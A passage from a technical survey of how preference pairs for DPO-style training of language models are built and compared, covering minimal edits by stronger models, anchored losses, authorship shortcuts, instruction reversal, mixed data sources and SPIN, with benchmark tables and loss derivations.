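In the cleaner comparison, against fresh attempts, the feedback adds only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Complaints seem to help the model little with self-contained requests. In the user evaluation, the revisions score 52.0 and the ranking method 51.3, which is too close to separate them. When the models also received a persona while answering, the revisions led by 54.9 to 52.5. A fairer comparison would use the same WildChat requests and a fixed set of pairs for both methods, with the reward model choosing among equal numbers of guided and unguided replies.

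### Rewrites guided by private thoughts

A follow-up message may leave out much of what the user disliked. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models and privately note their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these notes. One person preparing for a trip found the model's standard checklist generic, but in their next message they only asked for a structured breakdown.

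The researchers selected replies that had left people dissatisfied and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them using the recorded thought. For comparison, they had it rewrite replies from these conversations and from WildChat, using the user's next message instead. In each pair, the rewrite was the chosen side and the original reply was the rejected one. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set of pairs with DPO. The last column shows results adjusted for style.

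| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Arena-Hard win rate | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| WildChat, next message | 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| ThoughtTrace, next message | 450 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| ThoughtTrace, thoughts | 1,000 | 47.9 | 48.1 |

Thoughts beat messages by 3.9 points, or 4.5 after the adjustment. Both sets come from the same conversations, but thoughts revealed more than twice as many failures, which is a practical advantage of collecting them. Because the sets differ in size, the experiment can't show that a thought produces a better rewrite than a message does. That would require 450 pairs of each kind, ideally for the same replies.

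GPT-5.4 wrote the chosen replies in these pairs and a mixture of models wrote the rejected ones. The policy wrote neither side, so this is closer to editing by a stronger model than to RLHI. The experiment also lacks rewrites that GPT-5.4 made without feedback, so some of the rise from 24.6 to 44.0 or 47.9 may come from preferring a strong model's replies to a mixed group's, regardless of what users said.

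Users' thoughts should make the guessing problem worse, because the model is even less likely to work them out. When Jin, Li and colleagues had three leading models infer users' reactions from the conversation, the guesses averaged 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones. Yet many of the recorded complaints were about replies being too long, too formal or missing something relevant, and a model can learn to avoid such faults without knowing who is asking. Arena-Hard rewards that kind of general improvement, but it would not show whether the model had also begun to assume things about individual users that they never told it.

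## Failed responses edited by a stronger model

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) relies on a stronger model instead of a user's complaint. The policy answers a request, and the stronger model edits the answer as little as possible to produce the chosen side of the pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4 Turbo as the editor. It covered single requests, not conversations, and both models are now old, so its scores are useful only for comparing one kind of pair with another.

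In one example, a user provides a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it.

| Part of the answer | Llama's answer (rejected) | GPT-4 Turbo's edit (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Paris has "only 2 out of 5 restaurants" | Paris has 3 of the 5, listed by name |
| Frequency | 3 out of 5 are in Paris | 3 out of 5, or 60%, are in Paris |
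| Verdict | Highly relevant | Highly relevant, with a remark on Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" |
| Ending | Asks how the user would rate the example | No question |

The edit corrects a miscount, but it also adds a compliment to Paris and removes a question to the user. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. Asking for a more engaging answer lets the editor add its own style. They discarded edits that changed the length too much, but did not check that the original answer was a failure, so some rejected answers may have been good.

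### Four kinds of pairs for the same model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts to separate the effect of editing from that of having a stronger model write the answer. Word overlap is the share of the two answers' distinct tokens that appear in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Word overlap | Edit distance |
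|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | GPT-4 Turbo's edit | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Fresh outside answers | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| Judged self-sampled | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Judged outside | Better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |

The edits are larger than the name suggests, since an edited answer shares only slightly more words with the original than a second sample from Llama does. The judged outside pairs have a fairly low edit distance because their answers are shorter.

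The next table shows how many points each dataset moved Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a collection of questions with known answers. Each cell gives the change on the June 2024 version, where Llama started at 41.45, and then on the August version, where it started at 40.5. Anchored preference optimization (APO) has two forms. APO-zero is meant to raise the probability of the chosen text, and APO-down is meant to lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected texts.

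| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on the chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.95 / 2.70 |
| Fresh outside answers | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| Judged self-sampled | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| Judged outside | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |

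Minimal edits gave the best result on both tests, but only with APO-zero. With plain DPO, the self-sampled pairs did better on the June test and about equally well on the August test. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their score on the test itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, and using the better loss for each dataset, the edits led the self-sampled pairs by 1.3 points on both tests. That lead is modest, since a single score on a 988-question test has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the self-sampled pairs gained 7.63 points and the edits gained 5.08.

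The June gain was also uneven. About 4 of the 7.65 points came from trivia questions, where Llama's score rose from 34.3 to 49.2. Training on 29,000 edited general answers is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may partly have learned to present its answers differently.

Having a stronger model write the chosen side is not enough to make a preference pair useful. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen side and Llama the rejected side in both the dataset of edits and the dataset of fresh answers, yet training on the fresh answers made Llama worse on both tests, with DPO and with APO-zero.

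### Learning to tell two authors apart

SFT on the fresh answers helped more than SFT on the edits. The fresh answers caused harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's own answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain this by the fact that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between the two sides. If GPT-4 Turbo writes every chosen answer and Llama every rejected one, their habits of length, layout and tone differ in nearly every pair, while what makes one answer better, such as a corrected count or an added caveat, varies from prompt to prompt. The policy can therefore lower the loss on nearly every pair at once by adopting GPT-4 Turbo's habits. If this alone brings the margin to 3, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 and the weight on each pair drops from 0.5 to 0.05, which leaves less than a tenth of the original training signal for teaching quality.

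Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found an example of this shortcut. They collected one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 prompts, always marked Gemma's as chosen, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the pairs with DPO. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in the trained model's answers, five were parts of emojis and most of the others were formatting marks, such as those for bold text. These kinds of tokens were also more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly.

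The win rate rose to 11.5% when a reward model labelled the same pairs. It marked Mistral's answer as chosen in about 30% of them, so authorship predicted the label less reliably. But labelling by author also sometimes marks the worse answer as chosen, so the authorship shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

In a second experiment, Huang and Goyal used human-written solutions to school mathematics problems as the chosen side and Llama's own solutions as the rejected side. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The model wrote more digits, as the human solutions did, but in repetitive sentences with nonsensical calculations. Repetition is also a possible symptom of the squeezing effect, which may have contributed here because the model had no SFT on the human solutions first.

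*More is Less* (2025), a study of safety training, reports that a linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the policy's own by a wide margin, while the scores for two self-generated answers overlapped. A builder of preference pairs could run the same check before training to see how easily the chosen and rejected answers can be told apart. High separability is a warning sign of a shortcut but not proof of one, because a real improvement can also be easy to detect.

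Likelihood displacement does not explain why fresh answers did so much worse than edits. On held-out pairs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected text changed in very similar ways for the two datasets. APO-zero raised the probability of the chosen text in both, but the fresh answers still did harm.

Editing weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Llama's answers were on average 966 characters longer after DPO on minimal edits and 520 longer after APO-zero. With fresh answers, the increases were 597 and 243. The model may have learned from the edits that adding something makes an answer better.

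### Choosing a direction for the chosen text

DPO only requires the gap between the two sides to grow. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the loss should also depend on how good the chosen text is compared with what the policy already writes. Suppose the chosen answer rates 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the policy's usual answer 9. The pair is labelled correctly, but making the chosen answer more likely would make the policy worse. This is a practical concern because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, the source of the judged outside pairs.

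Let $r_w = \beta\Delta_w$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta_l$ be the changes in log-probability since the reference model, multiplied by beta. The two anchored losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero is lowest when the chosen text has become much more likely and the rejected text much less likely. APO-down is lowest when both have become less likely, the rejected text by far more.

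The results mostly match this reasoning. APO-zero was much better for the edits, which improve on Llama's answers, and APO-down was better for the judged outside pairs. The choice between the two mattered less for self-sampled pairs, where the chosen answer is close to the policy's usual quality. The exception is fresh outside answers, which neither version made useful.

Weak chosen text can still be useful in a pair. In the slides *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) show that a student model improved from 76.0% to 81.5% on school mathematics after DPO on pairs of weak data. Displacement may even help here, because the student doesn't need to produce either text.

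Hugging Face later used the anchored loss to align SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, in 2025, according to Weights & Biases. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that APO-zero improved on the SFT model by 15 to 20 points on instruction-following tests, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the new data.

### Do similar pairs help or harm?

Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs cause more displacement, but their CHES score measures similarity between hidden vectors, and edit distance did not predict displacement. CLAIR's pairs are similar in wording, so its success with them does not necessarily contradict that finding.

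The CHES score equals $\langle s_w, s_l - s_w\rangle$, so it is zero for two identical answers. If an edit only adds text, $s_l - s_w$ is roughly the negative of the sum of the added hidden vectors. Inner products between hidden vectors are nearly always positive, so such an edit should have a negative score, which predicts little displacement. An edit that shortens the answer should have a positive score. The length-adjusted score averages the hidden vectors instead of summing them, and near-copies should rank close to the top on it. The two scores could therefore give conflicting predictions for edited pairs, and neither group computed them for such pairs.

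The gradient formulas suggest that near-copies are unstable but not always harmful, because when the chosen and rejected gradients nearly match, small differences in their size determine whether the chosen text's log-probability rises or falls. Suppose the chosen text has gradient (2, 0) and the rejected text has gradient (2.2, 0.1). A training step that widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 1 lowers the chosen text's log-probability by 8. If the rejected gradient is (1.8, 0.1) instead, the same widening raises it by 8.

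The chosen text should have the larger gradient at first because it contains an editor's words, which are less likely under the model. As training makes the rejected text less likely, the gradient from that text grows and may become the larger one. This would fit D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' observation that DPO changed log-probabilities much as APO-zero did early in training and much as APO-down did later. But the same pattern appeared in all four datasets, so it is not specific to edits.

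APO-zero does not remove the problem at the start. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\left[\delta(r_w)\,g_w - \delta(r_l)\,g_l\right], \qquad \delta(r) = \sigma(r)\,(1 - \sigma(r))$$

Both weights are one quarter before training, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step and can lower the probability of the chosen text in the same way. Later steps differ. With beta at 0.1, suppose the log-probability of the chosen text has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected text by 30. The weights are then 0.235 and 0.045, so APO-zero pushes the chosen text up about five times as strongly as it pushes the rejected text down, whereas DPO still gives both the same weight. But if the log-probability of the chosen text itself falls by 30, its weight also shrinks to 0.045 and APO-zero does little to raise it again, whereas an SFT anchor keeps its full weight.

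In practice, APO-zero raised the probability of the edited answers. In June, switching to it from DPO added 7.1 points for the edits but only 0.65 for the self-sampled pairs, as one would expect if displacement had been making the edits less effective. In August, the same switch added 0.9 points for the edits and 0.15 for the self-sampled pairs. The anchored loss therefore seems to resolve the conflict in this experiment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

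Choosing pairs for similarity alone also helps little. Huang and Goyal selected pairs of Llama-2's own answers by a score that favors a large quality gap and a small distance between the texts. The model trained on these pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.4%. Selecting for small distance alone gave 14.8%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model.

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a strong contrast helps mainly because it tends to bring a better chosen response. This is another possible explanation for why the edits beat self-sampled pairs, where the better of two Llama answers is only slightly better than a typical one. It does not easily explain why GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers failed, since they were good enough to help when Llama imitated them.

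### Changing the instruction instead of the answer

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) obtain chosen text without an outside author. When the policy's response breaks an instruction, they change the instruction so that the response satisfies it. For example, if the policy writes 250 words when the limit is 200, they change the instruction to require at least 200 words.

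The method is for instructions with several constraints. Suppose one answer satisfies constraints A, B, C and D but fails E and F, while another satisfies only D, E and F. The first wins 4 to 3 under ordinary scoring, and DPO may then teach the policy to ignore E and F. If E and F are reversed in the instruction, the first answer satisfies all six constraints and the second satisfies only D. The loss also subtracts a small amount from the margin for each constraint on which the answers differ, so pairs with larger differences need a larger margin.

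Huang and colleagues also build the opposite pair, reversing A, B and C so that the second answer is preferred. The same text is therefore chosen under one instruction and rejected under another. A policy can't lower the loss on both pairs by favouring one answer's style regardless of the instruction, so adding the opposite pair blocks the authorship shortcut more directly than editing does.

The reverse preference optimization experiment sampled five answers per turn from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the trained models on SysBench, a set of five-turn conversations governed by a system prompt. The share of replies that met every constraint was 55.9% before training, 66.7% after DPO and 71.3% after reverse preference optimization. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, reverse preference optimization still reached 70.9%, so its larger number of pairs in the main run does not explain its lead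 over DPO. Both methods used self-sampled answers, so the experiment shows the value of cleaner comparisons but does not compare self-sampled text with edited text.

Editing often fails to produce an answer that meets every constraint when there are many. For instructions with at least five constraints, the best of five Llama answers met them all in 23% of cases, and revision by GPT-4o-mini raised this only to 28%. Reversal is meant to succeed every time, but in a manual check of 500 constraints, 8.4% of the reversals were unacceptable and another 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. For example, "must end with an exclamation mark" became "must end with a period", which a reply ending in a question mark also breaks. If errors are independent, a pair with three reversed constraints has only a 71% chance of containing no such errors.

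The method suits rules about length, format or content, but reversing a rule can't turn a false statement into a true one. Developers can also sample chosen text from the model itself by adding an instruction while it writes and removing that instruction for training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals that the model produced under a special system prompt. The developers used the model's own refusals for the chosen side. As with RLHI's revisions, the model may be less likely to produce such text once the instruction is gone.

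### Edits in the middle of a conversation

CLAIR edits a final answer, so no turns follow it. Suppose instead that the restaurant answer came mid-conversation and the user replied to Llama's closing question with "I'd say 8 out of 10". The edited answer contains no question, so this reply would no longer make sense.

RLHI avoids the problem by ending the pair at the edited turn. Both sides then share a real history, but the pair contains no evidence that the edit would have improved the rest of the conversation.

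To keep the later turns, one would have to show that the user would probably still have written them. Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the original turn, $a'$ the edited one and $u$ the user's next message. The ratio

$$\frac{P(u \mid h, a')}{P(u \mid h, a)}$$

should not be far below 1. With a program such as an online shop, a researcher can run the edited action and see whether the same page comes back. With people, a language model could estimate the ratio, and human readers could check whether they can tell edited conversations from intact ones. The training loss gives no warning, because it leaves out the user's messages.

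The policy's later turns also need checking. If an edit removes a mistake but leaves a later apology for it, the apology becomes part of the chosen text, and training makes the policy more likely to apologise when it has made no mistake.

Reverse preference optimization has a related problem with earlier turns. GPT-4o-mini wrote the conversation histories to follow the original system prompt, so after a reversal, the assistant's earlier replies may break the new rule while the chosen reply obeys it. This might teach the policy to follow the system prompt even when earlier replies did not, but it also trains the policy on histories that a consistent assistant would not produce.

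Replaying the conversation from the edited turn gives later turns that follow from it. The policy should write its own side of the replay, since Zhang and colleagues found that a stronger model's action often helps only when the stronger model also takes the actions that follow. A good test would run several replays from each of the original turn, the edited turn and a fresh attempt by the policy, then compare the average outcomes. Training should also include a control in which the stronger model rewords the failed turn but keeps its mistake. If using those rewordings as the chosen side helped as much as using real edits, the gain would come from the editor's style and not from the correction.

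## Single-turn comparisons of a model's own responses with outside ones

Data sources are easier to compare on single questions than on conversations, because the prompt stays the same whoever answers it. Most single-turn experiments compare a dataset in which the policy writes both responses with one in which outside models write both. The results therefore show how useful outside pairs are as a whole, but they are only indirect evidence about pairs that combine an expert's successful response with the policy's own failed one.

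### A stronger model's pairs against the policy's own

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy's own pairs with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scored them. Each model's best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had gone through SFT but little other post-training did clearly better with Qwen's pairs than with its own. Two instruction-tuned models did no better with Qwen's pairs. The table gives win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2.

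| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Written by Qwen | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Written by the policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Begun by Qwen, finished by the policy | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, which makes the Llama results a tie. Gemma's own pairs also led on two other prompt collections, by 0.3 and 3.7 points. Changing the outside model made a bigger difference than any of these gaps. Gemma scored only 57.2 when Athene-70B wrote the pairs instead of Qwen.

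Wang, Li and colleagues explain the results by a trade-off between quality and familiarity. Qwen's answers earned higher rewards but were less probable under the policy. They measure familiarity by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, then taking the geometric mean over the answer. Gemma's own answers scored 0.91 and Qwen's 0.54. On this account, better answers could help the Mistral model more, and unfamiliar ones could hurt it less. But Mistral was also the weaker model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its lack of post-training from the effect of its lower skill.

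### Letting the stronger model begin the answer

In InCo-DPO's own method, Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of each answer and the policy completes it. The reward model again picks the best and worst of five answers, so both the chosen and the rejected answer begin with Qwen's tokens.

A few opening tokens can change the whole answer. When one prompt asked the model to describe a specific event, the policy declined on its own but gave a detailed account after the opening "A few years ago". The reward model scored the account higher, though inventing such an event is not obviously an improvement. With Gemma, most of the gain in reward came from the first ten tokens, and a typical four-token opening lowered the familiarity score only from 0.91 to 0.90.

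The combined pairs beat the policy's self-sampled pairs by 2.5 to 4 points in the table. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but took the settings for self-sampled pairs from earlier work.

They also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's answers in its own tone, much like the test suggested earlier for SOTOPIA, in which the agent would reword GPT-4-turbo's messages. Rewriting kept the average reward at 0.151 and raised the familiarity score from 0.54 to 0.68. After DPO on the rewrites, Gemma scored 68.4 on AlpacaEval 2, the same as with its own answers and higher than the 65.8 it scored with Qwen's original wording. Unfamiliar wording seems to explain some of the outside pairs' disadvantage, if the rewrites preserved the content. When Gemma was trained on the rewrites with a variant of DPO that gives less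 weight to unfamiliar pairs, it scored 75.7, the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the paper.

### Right answers and open-ended writing

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested whether the better source of preference pairs depends on the task. They expected self-sampled pairs to help mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and expected the source to matter little in open-ended writing.

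One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either on UltraFeedback's existing response pairs or on pairs the model wrote itself for the same prompts. The same reward model labelled both datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on its own pairs scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback's pairs scored 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations.

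The direction fits the hypothesis, but each category contains only a fraction of the 805 prompts. If a category had 100 prompts, a win rate near 28% would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The benchmark also uses a model judge, so a higher win rate in mathematics does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

The evidence for mixing the sources is stronger. Li and Khashabi drew responses from the policy and the existing dataset with equal probability, keeping the total number of pairs the same. They repeated the experiment with a second model (Tulu 3 after SFT) and a second dataset (HelpSteer2). The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

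| Training pairs | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Outside | 27.9 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Self-sampled | 27.3 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Equal mix | 29.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The mix did best in all four columns, and the two pure sources were always within a point of each other. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points matches the average for Tulu 3 alone. For Llama 3.1, the average gain over the pure sources is 3.0 points.

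Outside responses might help by adding variety, but variety alone did not improve the trained model. Sampling Llama's own responses at higher temperatures made them more diverse but worse, and the trained model's score fell slightly, from 26.9 at temperature 1 to 26.2 at temperature 3. Keeping only the 40% of outside pairs with the highest total reward improved the mix further.

### Two stages of preference training

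The order of the sources can matter as much as their proportions. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models for two rounds, trying every order of UltraFeedback pairs and self-sampled pairs. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The scores are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 after SFT |
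|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Self-sampled | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside | Self-sampled | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Self-sampled | Outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Self-sampled | Self-sampled | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did best with its own pairs throughout. Zephyr gained far more from outside pairs at first, then far more from its own. Reversing that order lowered its score by 11 points. Phi-2 did slightly better with outside pairs, but all its scores are so low that the differences are mostly noise.

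Llama's own pairs had a much larger advantage here than in the comparison with Qwen, where they led by only 1.2 points. A likely reason is that models weaker than Llama wrote many of UltraFeedback's answers.

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model's responses reflect little of what the judge prefers, and training on diverse responses helps. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already produce good responses, and training on comparisons between high-quality responses helps.

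To test which stage the policy is in, they take two of its responses and two from the outside dataset for each prompt. The preference model compares every policy response with every outside one. If the outside responses win more often, the policy is in the first stage and should train on them. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses. Running the test on 2,000 prompts takes about 3% of the computation of one training epoch.

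The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for the initial Llama, 40% for the initial Zephyr and 23% for the initial Phi-2. After one round of outside pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, which correctly indicated that it should switch to self-sampled pairs. The test picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points in the table. The exception was Zephyr after a round of self-sampled pairs, where its responses won 58% of comparisons but outside pairs then added 8.5 points and self-sampled ones only 5.5. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same two sources with an adjustment for length, Zephyr's responses won only 46%, so the stage depends on the judge as well as the model.

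The test mostly measures which source writes better answers, but one control suggests that the stage of training also matters. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.8% of the time. In the first round, Llama's pairs brought Zephyr to 13.5, compared with 20.8 for UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs brought it to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more UltraFeedback pairs.

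Sun and colleagues attribute the first result to UltraFeedback's greater diversity, which they measure by how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers differ, but this could equally be called contrast. The two answers in an UltraFeedback pair often come from different models, whereas one model wrote both answers in each Llama pair. The first stage may therefore require clearer comparisons rather than more varied text.

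### Changing one side at a time

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately, but not their origin. The researchers ranked five outside answers per prompt by reward score, then trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 on different combinations of them. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Every result is an average over three seeds.

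| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score with UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second-worst | Worst | 25.8 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Second-best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second-worst | 34.5 |
| Best | Middle | 34.2 |
| Best | Second-best | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer raised it by at most 2.9. Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 or 1.4 points, while improving the chosen answers at a nearly constant gap added 7.1 or 8.7.

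A formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss helps explain the asymmetry. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer gains probability when it is more common on the chosen side than on the rejected side. Two very different sets of rejected answers can produce similar policies if they differ only in answers that rarely appear on the chosen side. The formula assumes the model can represent any distribution, so it cannot account for displacement between related answers.

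Adding a small amount of self-sampled data to these outside pairs improved results. The policy wrote eight answers to some prompts, and the best one replaced one side of the pair. According to the paper's algorithm, it became the chosen side if it beat the original chosen answer, and the rejected side otherwise. Changing 10% of the pairs this way raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Changing 20% gave almost the same results. Because the policy's answer can end up on either side, the gain doesn't show which side benefits from self-sampled data. The main text describes the added answers as rejected ones, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

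### Fixed demonstrations against fresh samples

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, when those answers are fixed and come from outside and the policy keeps generating new rejected answers as it trains. This setting is very close to pairing an expert demonstration with a failure.

The reason is that the policy's probabilities always sum to one. If training pushes down each answer as often as the policy produces it, the pushes cancel on average:

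$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

When beta is small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so only the term that raises the chosen answer's probability remains. Chen and Yuille's proof that the anchor and the contrast initially agree relies on the same cancellation.

In the experiment, the rejected answers added little to performance. DPO with fresh rejected answers scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same chosen answers. On a second dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

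This seems to conflict with ETO, where adding the agent's failures helped more than further imitation. But the cancellation requires an unfiltered sample of the policy's answers, and methods like ETO reject only attempts that scored worse than the expert's. If the rejected answers are a random sample of failures, their average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid y \text{ fails}\right] = \nabla\log P_\theta(\text{failure})$$

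Training against the model's own failed responses lowers the policy's overall probability of failing, which SFT on demonstrations does only indirectly. Checking that the rejected response really failed therefore adds information beyond the demonstration. The result also depends on fresh samples. When training reuses the same failures for several epochs, they no longer represent what the policy writes, and the squeezing effect can set in.

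### SPIN

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always treats the dataset's answer $y$ as chosen and the model's answer $y'$ as rejected, without checking which is better. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which a new version of the model learns to distinguish human text from the previous version's. SPIN uses the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ in place of beta. The model from the end of the last round, $\pi_t$, generates the rejected answers and also serves as the reference. After each round, the new model generates a new set of rejected answers.

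In one pair, the prompt is a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The chosen answer starts with a disclaimer about having no current data, then suggests buses. The rejected answer gives precise percentages, including 55% for cars.

Training stops making progress when the model's distribution matches the dataset's. An answer is then as likely to be chosen as rejected, so the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it cancel on average. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its global optimum only at this point. SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, and the quality of the demonstrations limits how good the model can become.

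The formula for the best DPO policy also shows how far an exact round of SPIN would move:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the model would match the data after one round, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 it would overshoot. For example, if the data contained two answers in proportions of 60% and 40% and the model gave each 50%, the next model would give them 98% and 2%. In practice, training ends well before the exact minimum, so the length of each round also matters.

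The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and 50,000 UltraChat prompts that the model had already seen in SFT. SPIN raised the model's average score on standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. With more SFT on the same dataset, performance plateaued or declined. SPIN's results were comparable to those of DPO with 62,000 additional preference pairs.

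ChatGPT generated the chosen answers, which come from UltraChat, although the paper calls them human. The experiment therefore paired a stronger model's text with the policy's own and is not direct evidence about human demonstrations. It also has no condition in which the chosen answers are the policy's own best ones.

SPIN's advantage over SFT is consistent with the proof that such pairs reduce to SFT. SPIN keeps one set of rejected answers for a whole round, so the cancellation in the proof is exact only at the start of the round. The two experiments also gave SFT different tasks, because Zephyr had already been trained on its demonstrations, while the chosen answers were new to Tulu 3.

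### Keeping SPIN stable

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, identified two weaknesses in SPIN. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the loss is the same for every policy, which they argue makes later rounds unstable. They also observed that the demonstrations could earn a higher reward than the model's answers while remaining less probable, because the reward measures how much an answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model.

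The first argument applies only to answers that match word for word, which is plausible for a short tool call but unlikely for a long reply. If the two answers merely come from the same distribution, they usually differ, and moving the model away from that distribution raises the expected loss. With a finite dataset, though, a model close to the target may fit chance differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

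Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the model before the first round, and removes the reference model:

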